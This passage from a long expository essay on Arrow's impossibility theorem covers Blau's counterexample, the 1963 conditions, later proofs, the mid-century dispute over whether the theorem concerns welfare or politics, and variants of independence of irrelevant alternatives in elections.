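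Without unrestricted domain, the profile in Step 2 may not be in the domain of f. In that profile, each of the three alternatives comes last in one of the three orderings. If preferences are single-peaked along one line, the middle of any three alternatives never comes last in anyone's ordering, so the domain excludes this profile.

Step 1 fails without weak Pareto. A rule that always returns the ranking xyz puts x above y whatever people prefer, so every group counts as decisive for x over y, but no group is decisive for y over x. Decisiveness for one ordered pair does not spread to all the others because the rule can contradict a unanimous preference.

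The Borda count shows why the proof needs IIA. In the earlier example with four candidates, the two voters who preferred B to A got that ranking in one profile but not in the other. Whether they prevail for B over A depends on where everyone ranks C and D, so the question has no single answer across profiles. With such a rule, Step 1 could establish a ranking in one profile but could not extend it to any other.

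### Blau's Glutton

The proof above uses the 1963 conditions. The theorem as Arrow stated it in 1951 was false. Blau found the error while working at Stanford, where Arrow taught, and published his finding in 1957. The economist Ken-ichi Inada had published alternative proofs of three results from Arrow's book in 1954, including this theorem, and Cato notes that Blau's objection also applies to Inada's proof of it.

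The weak point in Arrow's proof was its domain condition, which required only that there be three alternatives that people might rank in any way. Blau's counterexample has four alternatives, a, b, c and d, and at least three people, one of whom he named Glutton. Everybody ranks d either first or last, and may order a, b and c in any way. If Glutton ranks d first, everyone else ranks it last, and if he ranks it last, everyone else ranks it first. The collective ordering follows Glutton on a, b and c, and the others on d.

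Suppose Glutton ranks abcd, a second person dcba and a third dbca. The collective ordering is then dabc, which puts a above c although the other two both prefer c to a.

This rule meets all of Arrow's 1951 conditions. It always produces an ordering, because it places d first or last and ranks the rest as Glutton does. IIA holds because the ranking of a and b depends only on Glutton's preference between them, and the ranking of a and d depends only on the others' preferences between those two. Raising an alternative in individual orderings never lowers it in the collective ordering, and either member of any pair can be ranked above the other. Glutton is not a dictator, since his preferences don't affect the position of d.

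The proof breaks down at Step 1. Glutton prevails for a over b, but extending his power to a over d requires a profile in which everybody prefers b to d, and Blau's domain contains none. Arrow told Kelly that it had seemed obvious to him that non-dictatorship was "hereditary", meaning that if nobody is a dictator over all the alternatives, nobody is a dictator over any three of them. Glutton is a counterexample, because he is a dictator over a, b and c but over nothing else.

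Another result in the book, about preferences under restrictions that still leave people a lot of freedom, had the same flaw. Arrow said in 1986 that he suspected the result, or something like it, was true, but that he had never gone back to it.

### The 1963 conditions

Arrow immediately saw that the theorem would hold if f had to cover every logically possible profile, and Blau's corrected version also required this. Murakami (1961), in *A Note on the General Possibility Theorem of the Social Welfare Function*, accepted the criticism but objected that the revised theorem rested on far stronger assumptions than Arrow's and so seemed to lose much of its practical significance. The revised theorem no longer applied directly to the selfish consumers Arrow had wanted to cover, because their selfishness rules out many profiles in advance.

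The proof does not need the full strength of unrestricted domain. Each step involves three alternatives at a time, so we need only assume that people might rank every three alternatives, not just some three, in any way. Blau's example lacks this *free triple property* because people can order a, b and c freely, but not a, b and d. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions the property among the weaker conditions that can replace unrestricted domain. Selfish consumers do not fully satisfy even this, since a selfish person will not prefer a distribution that gives her less of every good. Arrow still thought in 1986 that there was a better correction than the one he had adopted.

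In the 1963 edition Arrow required unrestricted domain and replaced positive association and citizens' sovereignty with weak Pareto. The two changes are connected, because deriving weak Pareto from the older conditions works only if the domain includes the profile in which everyone ranks x first. Blau proved that citizens' sovereignty and weak Pareto are equivalent given a universal domain, positive association and IIA.

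Arrow had also used positive association in his original proof. As Cato explains, it guarantees that a group that prevails against everybody else is decisive, because additional support can only help it. After Arrow dropped the condition, he needed another way to show this, and the replacements in Step 1 provide it.

### Later proofs

Arrow felt that the right approach would make his theorem obvious. He told Kelly that all the proofs he had seen needed a trick, though perhaps not a big one. For a while he hoped that the *ultrafilter*, a mathematical structure that describes which groups are decisive, would provide that approach. But proving that the decisive groups form an ultrafilter took essentially all the original calculations. Economists and computer scientists have kept looking for a better proof, and some of the newer ones show something that the standard proof does not show.

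D'Antoni (2024), in *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow*, looks for a cycle instead of a dictator. He leaves out ties and shows how to find, for each rule that meets weak Pareto and IIA but has no dictator, a profile that produces a cycle. With three people, only eight rules need checking, because each rule is fixed once we know, for each person, who wins when she disagrees with the other two. Three of the rules each copy one person's ordering, one is majority rule, one sides with the minority whenever people disagree, and three each reverse one person's preferences unless everybody agrees.

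Condorcet's profile produces a cycle under both majority and minority rule. For the rule that reverses person 1, suppose the three people rank the alternatives zyx, yzx and zxy. Everybody prefers z to x, so the rule puts z above x. People disagree about the other two pairs, so the rule reverses person 1's preferences for y over x and z over y. It therefore puts x above y and y above z, which completes a cycle.

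Checking every rule soon becomes impractical, since there are 128 of them with four people and more than two billion with six. D'Antoni's general method therefore takes a group that prevails and contains no smaller group that does. If it has several members, split it into two parts. Neither part prevails, so whenever one of them stands alone against everybody else, everybody else wins. Let the first part rank zxy, the second xyz, and everybody outside the group yzx. The whole group gets x above y. Everybody except the first part gets y above z, and everybody except the second part gets z above x. This is Condorcet's profile with groups in place of individuals, and it uses the same three orderings as Step 2. There, transitivity forced one of the two parts to be decisive. Here neither part is, so transitivity fails. (If the smallest group that prevails is a single person who is not a dictator,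 a profile like the one for the reversing rule does the job.)

The construction justifies a common description of Arrow's theorem as a generalisation of Condorcet's paradox. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, extend it to orderings with ties. They also prove that there is always a profile whose collective result contains a cycle running through all the alternatives. This is a stronger result because a cycle of only three alternatives may leave a fourth ranked above them for the group to choose, whereas a cycle through all of them, they point out, leaves no first-ranked candidate. Livson, Pritam and Prokopenko (2026), in *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox*, translate the theorem into a statement about surfaces, some of which, like the Klein bottle, have no consistent difference between clockwise and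 anticlockwise. They offer this as a reformulation, not a separate proof.

In *Dictatorial profiles* (October 2026), the economist Agustín Bonifacio separates the question of what makes a rule dictatorial from the question of why Arrow's conditions lead to dictatorship. He calls a profile dictatorial if the collective ordering matches someone's own ordering and nobody with a different ordering can change the collective ordering alone. He proves, without using weak Pareto or IIA, that if every profile is dictatorial, the same person is the dictator in all of them. He then shows that under IIA, any profile that is not dictatorial leads to a violation of weak Pareto.

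At the end of that second argument, Bonifacio first reaches a profile in which nobody holds the collective ordering. Suppose the collective ordering is xyz, while three people rank yxz, xzy and zyx. Change the first two rankings to yzx and zxy. Nobody's preference between x and y or between y and z has changed, so by IIA the collective ordering still has x above y and y above z, and therefore x above z. But all three people now prefer z to x. The proof covers only strict preferences, and only the part about what makes a rule dictatorial needs a finite population.

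Many other proofs identify a single person whose change of mind changes the result. The economist John Geanakoplos starts with a profile in which everybody ranks b last, so that weak Pareto puts b last collectively, and then moves b to the top of one person's ordering after another. The collective ordering must always rank b first or last. Suppose instead that it ranked a at least as good as b and b at least as good as c. If everybody then moved c above a, nobody's ranking of b against a or c would change, because b is at the top or bottom of each person's ordering. By IIA and transitivity, a would still be collectively at least as good as c, but everybody would now prefer c to a, which contradicts weak Pareto. So b must jump from the bottom to the top of the collective ordering when one particular person's ordering changes, and that person can be shown to be the dictator.

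Nipkow (2026), in *Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite*, wrote out two of Geanakoplos's proofs in Isabelle, a program that checks every inference in a proof. He also used one of them to derive the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem about tactical voting. Isabelle would reject a proof with a mistake like Arrow's, where an assumption looks too obvious to need an argument.

The program cannot check whether the formal conditions are the ones Arrow meant, however. In Nipkow's first version, which allows ties, IIA is slightly stronger than Arrow's condition. It requires that whether b ranks above a depend only on which people prefer b to a, and so treats people who are indifferent like those who prefer a. Majority comparison violates this requirement. If one person prefers b and another is indifferent, b wins, but if the second person comes to prefer a, the two alternatives tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia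 warns against confusing a condition of this kind with Arrow's. In Nipkow's second version nobody is indifferent, so the two conditions are equivalent.

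## Welfare or politics: economists dispute what the theorem is about, 1952 to 1977

Arrow's first critics mostly accepted his proof, which works whatever the alternatives and orderings stand for, but they disputed what the theorem was about. In the 1950s and 1960s, several leading economists argued that it might well apply to political decisions but had no bearing on their own field, welfare economics, which judges whether one economic state of affairs is better than another. Their position was almost the reverse of today's usual correction, that the theorem covers more than voting.

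Arrow had provoked them by claiming in his book that Bergson's W, which gives each social state a number based on people's utilities, had the same mathematical form as his own function f, so the theorem ruled it out too. Mongin (2006), in *A Concept of Progress for Normative Economics*, examines what this claim requires. Bergson assumes that people care only about their own consumption and work, so the theorem has to hold when all preferences are of that kind. A version of it does, although complete proofs came only in the 1980s, according to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005), in *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated*. A Bergson function would also have to satisfy Arrow's other conditions, especially IIA. Mongin objects that Arrow only repeated that these conditions were reasonable in general, when he needed to show that Bergson had already accepted them, perhaps without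 noticing.

### Little and Bergson: whose ordering is it?

The British economist Ian Little replied in 1952 that if tastes change, we may expect a new ordering of social states, but it need not bear any particular relation to the old one. We have "a new world and a new order", as the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes him. IIA does impose a relation. If everybody still ranks tax schemes x and y as before, the collective ranking of x and y must stay the same, even if people's other preferences change in many ways. Yet if an observer learns from the new preferences that the people who gain from x now need expensive medicine, the observer might reasonably give their gains more weight.

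Little also distinguished a rule for reaching decisions from a judgement about welfare. A decision rule is a way to settle on an outcome when people disagree about what is good, and the outcome need not match anyone's view. A voter on the losing side of an election can accept the result as binding and still think it bad for the country.

Bergson agreed in 1954, and he and Little described the welfare economist as a kind of consultant to a client, who may be a minister or a citizen wondering whether to support a tax reform. The economist organises the client's value judgements into an ordering, which should be consistent because it belongs to one person. On this view, society has no ordering of its own for the theorem to rule out.

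Bergson also doubted that a political procedure needs consistent results if we judge it by its consequences. As Saito explains in *Arrow's Social Ordering as Moral Obligation*, Bergson reasoned that when majorities cycle, policy may return to where it started, but the winners change from vote to vote and nobody loses every time. Bergson concluded that "a minority fearful of majority exploitation would not be at all concerned".

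The picture of the economist as a consultant is less secure. Mongin points out that the client must first form an ordering, and that welfare economists had never been neutral about how. They always required it to respect unanimous preferences, for instance. Once they have views about how to build the ordering from individual preferences, Arrow's conditions are at least possible requirements too, even if the client ends up rejecting them.

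### Samuelson's single profile

The American economist Paul Samuelson had developed Bergson's idea in his *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947), and economists came to speak of the Bergson–Samuelson function. In a 1967 essay, "Arrow's Mathematical Politics", he said he would "export Arrow from economics to politics". Three people can rank three alternatives in 2,197 different ways, and Arrow's f must give a result for each. A Bergson function, Samuelson wrote, needs "one and only one" of them. Technology and the quantities of goods may vary, but the preferences are always those of the society's actual members. IIA compares the results for two profiles, so it has no content when there is only one.

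Samuelson added that the one profile could be any of the 2,197. In 1977 the economist Amartya Sen replied that if Samuelson would supply an ordering for whichever profile turned up, he had accepted unrestricted domain and rejected only the idea that orderings for different profiles should be connected. Arrow argued similarly in 1983 that since Bergson and Samuelson wanted every society to have a welfare function, the question was whether the functions of different societies should be consistent with one another.

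As Fleurbaey and Mongin conclude, the number of profiles was therefore a distraction, and the real disagreement was the one Little had identified in 1952. Samuelson could have rested his case on rejecting the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), but in 1967 he refused to. He compared choosing which of Arrow's conditions to drop to asking "which triplet one should put up for adoption", and he disagreed with the many people who would have given up IIA.

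### Buchanan's objection and Arrow's replies

The American economist James Buchanan criticized the theorem on different grounds in 1954. He objected to calling a group rational or irrational at all, because he thought this treated the group as an organism with a life apart from its members. He wrote that voting and the market rest on a "philosophy of individualism which presumes no social utility" (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2017). In *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Gordon Tullock likewise treated the individual as the only real decision-maker (one chapter is online as Econlib's *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*).

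Like Bergson, Buchanan saw some good in cycles. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, every decision is provisional and the losers can reopen the question, whereas a consistent majority could impose its will permanently. Buchanan also argued that the theorem does not apply to the market, because people who buy and sell make no collective decision. In his view, the market is neither more nor less consistent than the separate choices of its participants.

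Denis (2017), in *The Austrians and the Arrow Impossibility Theorem*, rejects all of this. Denis argues that by "rational" Arrow meant only that the collective ranking is complete and transitive, which does not require a group mind. A group with a consistent ranking can still change its decision later if preferences or information change. Trading also leads to an allocation of resources, whether or not anybody intended it, so we can ask whether such results are consistent. The reply about the group mind succeeds, but the reply about cycles is weaker, because Buchanan and Bergson were concerned with a minority facing a majority whose preferences do not change. The market produces one allocation, not a ranking of all possible allocations, so anyone who applies the theorem to it first has to explain how it ranks the rest.

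Arrow answered his critics in a chapter he added to the 1963 edition. He explained that by "collective rationality" he meant only that a group's choices fit together as an ordering, and he gave a practical reason for wanting this. The final choice should not depend on the path the group takes to it, as it does when majorities cycle. (The economist Charles Plott later studied path independence formally.)

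This argument applies to any group that has to make decisions, whether or not we think the group has a mind. But it assumes that path dependence is a fault, and a minority that hopes to reopen the question may disagree.

Arrow also noted that Buchanan and Tullock themselves made the choice of a constitution the central step in designing a method of social choice. He called his own function f a "constitution," a term that distinguishes it from Bergson's W. Choosing a constitution requires comparing possible rules by their general properties, which was Arrow's subject.

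Arrow accepted Little's distinction between decisions and welfare judgements, writing that "it is indeed a social decision process with which I am concerned". But he partly withdrew the concession by holding that such a process is a proper "explication" of social welfare, meaning a precise replacement for a vague, intuitive idea. Saito traces this view to the philosopher Karl Popper, whom Arrow quoted as saying that some metaphysical doctrines are really rules of method that people have mistaken for things. Arrow saw no need for a social good beyond what an acceptable process would produce. Little disagreed, and it does not seem incoherent for the loser of an election to call the result bad for the country.

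### Impossibility with a single profile

Samuelson's argument about profiles led several economists to look for an impossibility result that used only one profile. Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng found one in 1976, Robert Parks found one independently in the same year, and Robert Pollak stated the result more neatly in 1979. Because IIA places no restriction on a single profile, they replaced it with *neutrality*, a condition under which the collective ranking of two alternatives may depend only on who prefers which. If each person ranks x against y in the same way as z against w, the collective ranking must also treat the two pairs alike. In symbols, for any alternatives x, y, z and w, if x Pᵢ y ⇔ z Pᵢ w and y Pᵢ x ⇔ w Pᵢ z for every i, then x R y ⇔ z R w.

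They also assumed that the profile is varied enough that every possible pattern of preferences over three alternatives occurs for some three alternatives. If the collective relation is an ordering and satisfies weak Pareto and neutrality, then some person's strict preferences are all collective preferences.

Samuelson gave a geometric argument for two people, which Fleurbaey and Mongin reproduce. Each alternative is a point on a plane. The further right it lies, the better person 1 likes it, and the higher it lies, the better person 2 likes it. Points c and d both lie below and to the right of a point x, with d higher and further right than c. Person 1 prefers both to x and person 2 prefers x to both, so by neutrality society must rank c and d the same way against x. They cannot both tie with x, because they would then tie with each other, although both people prefer d to c. Society must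 therefore prefer both to x or x to both. If it prefers c and d, it sides with person 1, and by neutrality it must do so whenever the two disagree. If it prefers x, it must always side with person 2.

Arrow's own proof reaches a result very similar to neutrality, but in more steps. It derives from weak Pareto, IIA and unrestricted domain that a group which prevails over one pair of alternatives prevails over every pair. Sen therefore thought that anyone who objects to neutrality also has to question Arrow's theorem, and that "there isn't much of a line to draw between them".

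A dictator over a single profile is less alarming, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes the Norwegian theorist Aanund Hylland, who observed that such a person's preferences merely coincide with the collective ones in the only case under consideration. The procedure can still be democratic even if the same person happens to win on every issue.

Samuelson attacked neutrality in 1977 with an example about 100 chocolates. Person 1 has all of them and person 2 has none. An observer thinks it would be better to take one chocolate from person 1 and give it to person 2, so she ranks the division (99, 1) above (100, 0). Both people are selfish, so person 1 prefers (100, 0) to both (99, 1) and (0, 100), while person 2 prefers either of those to (100, 0). Neutrality therefore requires the observer to rank (0, 100) above (100, 0) as well, which means she must also approve of giving person 2 all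 the chocolates.

This objection is strong when the question is who gets what, as it usually is in welfare economics. Pearce (2021) allows in *Individual and Social Welfare* that neutrality may be quite reasonable in other cases, such as choosing from a list of public projects.

Even so, most specialists accepted Parks's conclusion that a Bergson function must either be dictatorial or compare different people's utilities. Mongin attributes the impasse to the two sides' different understandings of W. The social choice theorists assumed that, unless W compares utilities, the same W must apply whatever numbers we use to represent people's preferences, and this assumption brings in neutrality. But Samuelson had written in 1947 that if we switch to other numbers for the same preferences, we should change W too, so that all social decisions stay the same. Such a function can take account of what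 people have, as well as who prefers what.

Samuelson sketched a function of this kind in 1977, and Fleurbaey and Mongin worked out a precise version. For each person, the function finds the fraction of the total stock of goods that he or she would like exactly as much as his or her own bundle. It then ranks divisions of the stock by the smallest of these fractions, the larger the better. Suppose Ann and Bob share ten loaves of bread and ten bottles of wine, and Ann likes a loaf and a bottle equally. The table gives the fractions for two divisions, x and y, under two assumptions about Bob.

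| | Ann gets | Ann's fraction | Bob gets | Bob's fraction if he likes both goods equally | Bob's fraction if he likes only bread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 8 loaves | 40% | 2 loaves, 10 bottles | 60% | 20% |
| y | 2 loaves, 4 bottles | 30% | 8 loaves, 6 bottles | 70% | 80% |

If Bob likes both goods equally, the smallest fraction is 40 per cent in x and 30 per cent in y, so x is better. If he likes only bread, it is 20 per cent in x and 30 per cent in y, so y is better. Ann's preference decides the first case and Bob's the second, so neither is a dictator. If both prefer the same division, both fractions are larger there, so weak Pareto holds. The calculation uses only each person's ranking of bundles of goods and never compares how much pleasure Ann and Bob feel.

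The function violates IIA, because the collective ranking of x and y changes even though Ann prefers x to y and Bob prefers y to x under both assumptions. It also relies on the value judgement that the person with the smaller fraction has the stronger claim. Bergson and Samuelson had always said that such judgements must come from ethics. Arrow's theorem and the single-profile results therefore do not rule out their function, but only because it gives up IIA. Samuelson acknowledged this in 1987, when he wrote that third alternatives seem to "force themselves legitimately into our binary choices". In 1983 Arrow had called it "quite confused" to think that his theorem made Bergson's function self-contradictory, although he had claimed much the same in 1950.

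### One theorem, two readings

In 1977 Sen made Little's distinction more useful. He separated collective orderings that are judgements of what is better for society from those that are the output of a process by which a group decides what to do. The mathematics is the same for both, but the reasons for accepting Arrow's conditions differ.

Sen illustrated the difference with a cake that three selfish people have to share. Under majority rule, a proposal to take a slice from one of them and divide it between the other two wins by two votes to one, even if the loser already has the least. We may accept this as the result of a vote for the sake of having a fair procedure, but it is hard to take seriously as a judgement about welfare, because it does not depend on how much each person has.

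An observer who judges welfare may look at such facts, so working only with orderings is a severe restriction for her. The theorem then gives her a reason to use more information, and Sen had been studying since 1970 what follows if people's utilities are comparable. Officials who count votes have only the ballots, and they would be abusing their office if they gave the poor extra votes. The restriction is natural for them, but the demand for a complete and transitive ranking needs more defence, since a decision process may only have to produce a decision.

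The meaning of non-dictatorship also changes. A dictator is someone whose interests always come first in a welfare judgement, but someone whose view always prevails in a decision process. So Little and Samuelson were right that the theorem does not settle what welfare economists can say. But Arrow's framework covers welfare judgements that satisfy his conditions, and "politics" is too narrow a name for its subject.

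### Pearce: a theorem about information

Pearce, an economist at New York University, blames the whole dispute on *logical positivism*, the doctrine that only statements verifiable by observation are meaningful. In the 1930s and 1940s many economists concluded that a person's choices reveal a ranking and that talk of how strongly the person feels is meaningless. On that view, the positions of other alternatives in the ranking give no information about a preference for x over y, so IIA seems harmless. Pearce thinks this is why Samuelson defended for so long a condition that his own theory violated, and why the profession came to an "unnatural interpretation" of the theorem as a disturbing paradox.

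He first argues that rankings alone are too little to go on. Four of five kindergarten children prefer x to y, and the fifth prefers y to x. An observer who knows only this will probably choose x. She then learns that the four get 1,001 toys each under x and 1,000 under y, while the fifth is gravely ill and receives treatment only under y. Nobody's ranking has changed, but she will change her mind. (With two alternatives, IIA plays no part in the example.)

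Pearce then supposes that rankings really are all the observer has, and shows that she should still reject IIA. She begins with a list of possible states of the world, each of which describes what every alternative would be like for every person. For each state s and alternative a, a number uₛ(a) represents how much a's being chosen in that state counts for her, including how likely she thinks the state is. When she learns the profile ρ, she discards the states that do not fit it and ranks the alternatives by the sum over the remaining states:

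V(a | ρ) = Σ uₛ(a).

Numerical totals always yield an ordering. She has not ruled out any profile in advance, so her rule has an unrestricted domain. Pearce assumes that if everybody prefers x to y in some state, then uₛ(x) is greater than uₛ(y), and weak Pareto follows by addition. He also assumes that she has no reason to treat one person differently from another, so nobody is a dictator. By Arrow's theorem, her rule must violate IIA.

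A rational and impartial observer therefore cannot satisfy IIA, so it is not a requirement of rationality. Pearce restates the theorem accordingly: "If you insist on throwing away critical ordinal information, bad things will happen." The mathematician Donald Saari had reached a similar reading in 1995 by geometric methods. The argument is convincing for a person who judges welfare, although it does not tell her how much weight to give the additional information.

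A footnote in Pearce's paper credits the economist Piotr Dworczak with an example from the Bible. Two women claim a baby, and King Solomon proposes to cut it in half. The first woman would rather give the baby up than see it killed, while the second would rather have it killed than let the first woman keep it. Solomon gives the baby to the first. If their attitudes to the killing had been reversed, he would have given it to the second. In both cases each woman most wants the baby herself, so under IIA Solomon would have to decide both cases the same way. He can tell the cases apart only by asking about killing the baby, which nobody should choose. But his method works because the false mother reveals her real preferences. If she had given the same answer as the real mother, Solomon could not have told which woman was lying.

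## Choosing a winner instead of ranking everyone

An election for mayor is a decision process in Sen's sense, and it only has to choose a mayor, not rank the losers. Arrow's theorem, however, concerns rules that rank every alternative. Smith (2005), in *The voting impossibilities of Arrow, Gibbard & Satterthwaite, and Young*, calls this the theorem's most obvious deficiency, because most people expect a voting system to name a winner.

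### One list and one winner

An election that only has to choose a winner can be described by a social choice function F, which assigns to each profile (R₁, …, Rₙ) one winner F(R₁, …, Rₙ) from the list of candidates X. We can rewrite Arrow's conditions for F. Unrestricted domain stays the same. Weak Pareto now requires that y never wins if everybody strictly prefers some other candidate x to y. A dictator is now a person whose favourite always wins. The collective ordering condition no longer applies, because F does not rank the candidates.

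IIA is harder to adapt because its usual form concerns the collective ranking of x and y. Arrow originally stated it in terms of choices. He wrote C(S) for the alternatives the group would choose from a set S, which are those it ranks highest in S. His condition was that if each person orders the members of S the same way in two profiles, C(S) must be the same in both. When the choices come from a collective ordering, checking sets of two is enough, which gives the pairwise condition.

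If there is only one list, S is always X. Two profiles in which everyone orders all of X the same way are the same profile. The choice version of IIA then requires only that the same rankings always produce the same winner, and every function does that. So the condition is empty, and ordinary rules pass. With three or more voters and a fixed way of breaking ties, plurality and the Borda count both meet all the rewritten conditions. If everybody prefers x to y, then y gets no first places under plurality and fewer points than x under the Borda count, and one voter can always be outvoted. (Both rules are still open to tactical voting, but that is a different theorem.)

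### When the list can change

The conflict returns if the rule must also choose from shorter lists and, for each profile, its choices must fit one ordering of X, so that it always chooses the highest-ranked member of the list. The choices from pairs then determine the whole ordering, IIA applies to each pair, and Arrow's proof holds.

Suppose three voters rank ABC and two rank BCA, and we use the Borda count with two points for first place, one for second and none for third. B gets 7 points, A gets 6 and C gets 2, so B wins. Without C, A beats B by 3 votes to 2. No single ordering yields both results, because the first requires B above A and the second requires A above B.

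With C absent, officials could leave C on the ballots but not let C win, or they could erase C's name and count again. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) discusses these methods as the global and the local Borda count, respectively.

| Available candidates | Global Borda (full ballots) | Local Borda (missing names erased) |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | B, by 7 to 6 and 2 | B, by 7 to 6 and 2 |
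| A, B | B, by 7 to 6 | A, by 3 to 2 |
| A, C | A, by 6 to 2 | A, by 3 to 2 |
| B, C | B, by 7 to 2 | B, by 5 to 0 |

Global Borda's choices all fit the ordering BAC. But its choice between A and B depends on where voters rank C, even though C isn't available, so it violates the choice version of IIA. Local Borda satisfies this condition for every list because it uses only the voters' rankings of the candidates on that list. However, its choices from pairs fit only the ordering ABC, while it chooses B from the full list, so no single ordering fits all its choices. Arrow's theorem implies that no rule can have both properties unless one voter is a dictator, though a rule can have either one alone.

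Smith tries to close this gap by extracting a ranking from a rule that only names winners. He removes the winner, runs the rule again on the remaining candidates to find second place, and so on. In the example this gives B, then A, then C. Arrow's theorem applies to the resulting ranking, so if it meets unanimity and IIA, there is a dictator. Smith finds this unsatisfying because it demands IIA of a somewhat unnatural ordering. He then offers a version in which the rule names a winner and a loser based on some partial ordering. But he also requires that if a is not below b and b is not below c, then a is not below c. This turns the partial ordering into a full ranking with ties, so he is again assuming something that elections don't need.

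### Three conditions called IIA

The same five voters help to separate three ideas that people call independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Arrow's condition keeps the candidates fixed and varies the preferences. Suppose the two BCA voters change their ranking to BAC. Three voters still prefer A to B and two still prefer B to A, but A now leads B by 8 points to 7. IIA forbids this kind of reversal. Blin (1976), in *How Relevant Are 'Irrelevant' Alternatives*, suggests that "independence of preferences for irrelevant alternatives" would be a more accurate name, because no alternative appears or disappears.

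Some theorists think this change should matter. Maskin argues in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* that IIA is too strict because it stops a rule from responding to how strongly people feel. His weaker condition applies only if each person also has the same number of alternatives between x and y in both profiles. The two voters who moved from BCA to BAC had one candidate between B and A and now have none, so the condition allows the collective ranking to change. Maskin proves that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies this condition together with several others that nearly all familiar rules meet.

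There is also a two-profile condition designed for rules that name a winner, which *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* (2025) adapts from the economist Ariel Rubinstein. If A wins, and then only the margin between two other candidates, C and D, changes, a fourth candidate, B, cannot become the winner. The Borda count satisfies this condition because a candidate's total depends only on that candidate's margins against the others.

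The second idea is consistency when a candidate is removed. Here the preferences stay fixed while the list of candidates changes. If a rule chooses x from a list, it must still choose x after other candidates are removed. Sen called this condition α, and others call it Chernoff's axiom. Local Borda violates it because it chooses B from all three candidates but not from A and B alone. Global Borda satisfies it, as does any rule that always chooses the highest available alternative in one ordering.

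Freedom from spoilers concerns who stands for election. In the example, C is a spoiler because B wins if C stands and A wins if C does not. The same happens under global Borda. Officials can keep counting a candidate who has withdrawn, but they have no rankings to count for one who never stood. So a rule can be consistent when candidates withdraw after the vote and still have spoilers.

Arrow's condition, applied to one list at a time, does not exclude spoilers either. Suppose a rule copies one particular BCA voter when there are three candidates and uses majority voting when there are two. It meets IIA on each list separately, yet C's entry still changes the winner from A to B. Conversely, Holliday and Pacuit construct a rule that is consistent under removal but violates IIA. In their rule, x defeats y exactly when everybody prefers x to y and a majority ranks some third candidate z below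 x but not below y. If everybody ranks the candidates xzy, x defeats y. If everybody ranks them xyz, x does not, although nobody's preference between x and y has changed. Removing candidates can only take away reasons for a defeat, so an undefeated candidate stays undefeated. Their rule would be a poor way to run an election, but the two examples show that neither condition implies the other.

Writers on elections often conflate these ideas. *Single-Winner Voting with Alliances* (2024) explains Arrow's theorem by saying that under every reasonable rule, removing a losing candidate may change the result. Usher (2017), in *Interpreting Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, argues that the theorem is really about spoilers. He imagines seven people who must all eat the same sandwich. Three prefer ham to turkey to cheese, two prefer turkey to ham to cheese, and two prefer cheese to turkey to ham. Ham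 wins under plurality with three votes, but without cheese, turkey would beat ham 4 to 3.

Usher thinks the theorem is almost obvious on this reading. He argues that under any rule, x might narrowly beat y until z enters and takes enough support from x to let y win. But this cannot happen under majority comparison, because z's entry does not affect the vote between x and y. Majority comparison fails to guarantee an ordering, but Usher never mentions orderings in his argument.

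A better argument for a similar conclusion doesn't need Arrow's theorem. Holliday and Pacuit prove that no rule can be consistent under removal if it decides every two-candidate election by majority. Suppose the majority preferences among A, B and C form a cycle and the rule elects A. One of the other candidates, say C, beats A by a majority. If B withdraws, C wins, so B was a spoiler. The same happens whichever of the three the rule elects. The proof needs only one profile, and the rule doesn't have to rank the losers.

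### The dead candidate

Some of the confusion goes back to Arrow. To illustrate IIA, his book describes an election in which a candidate dies after the voters have filed their rankings. Surely, he says, we should choose among the survivors by "blotting out completely the dead candidate's name" from each ranking.

The philosopher Bengt Hansson argued in 1973 that Arrow had confused independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) with a different condition. IIA compares two sets of preferences, but in Arrow's example nobody's preferences change and only the list of candidates gets shorter. Blin agrees that the example is unrelated to the condition as Arrow stated it, and credits Charles Plott with noticing this too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is also unclear why Arrow thought the example involved two sets of preferences.

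Georges Bordes and Nicolaus Tideman defended Arrow in 1991. They argued that he had in mind a stronger condition, which implies IIA, but that his model was too simple to state it. Arrow fixed the set of alternatives, so he could not distinguish a candidate who is on the ballot from one who is not. Holliday and Pacuit state a condition of this kind. If everyone ranks x against y the same way in two elections, then x defeats y in both or in neither, whoever else is running. They prove that a rule whose defeats never form a cycle meets this condition exactly when it makes no difference whether officials erase the names of candidates who aren't running or leave them on the ballots. They suggest that Arrow would have stated IIA this way if he had let the set of alternatives vary.

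The defence's logic seems right. If two profiles agree about the survivors, their ballots are identical once the dead candidate is removed, so the choice must be the same. The story therefore supports the choice version of IIA for the list of survivors, though indirectly.

However, the story supports it for that list only. Arrow's theorem needs IIA for every list, including every pair, and in most elections nearly all the candidates survive. The same problem affects a reason that Arrow added in 1963, that we can observe people's preferences among the available alternatives but not among unavailable ones. As Hansson pointed out, this concerns the one list that is actually available. In the US presidential election of 2000, it may be reasonable to ignore what voters thought of Abraham Lincoln when we compare George W. Bush with Al Gore. IIA also tells us to ignore what they thought of Ralph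 Nader, who was on the ballot. The political scientist Gerry Mackie, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia cites for this example, calls it an equivocation on the word "irrelevant". (Blin himself defends IIA on other grounds, as a protection against tactical voting.)

### How much a weaker ordering gains

If an election does not need a complete ranking, perhaps we can keep IIA and require less than an ordering. Arrow wanted an ordering so that the final choice would not depend on the path taken to reach it, and in 1973 Plott stated this as an exact condition, *path independence*. If a group divides the alternatives into smaller lists, chooses from each, and then chooses among those picks, the result must be the same however the group divides the alternatives.

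Majority voting is not path independent in Condorcet's cycle, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If the group first votes within {A, B} and {B, C} and then between the two winners, it ends with A. If it starts with {A, C} and {B, C} instead, it ends with B. But Plott found that path independence doesn't require a full ordering. It is enough for strict collective preference to be transitive, even if ties are not.

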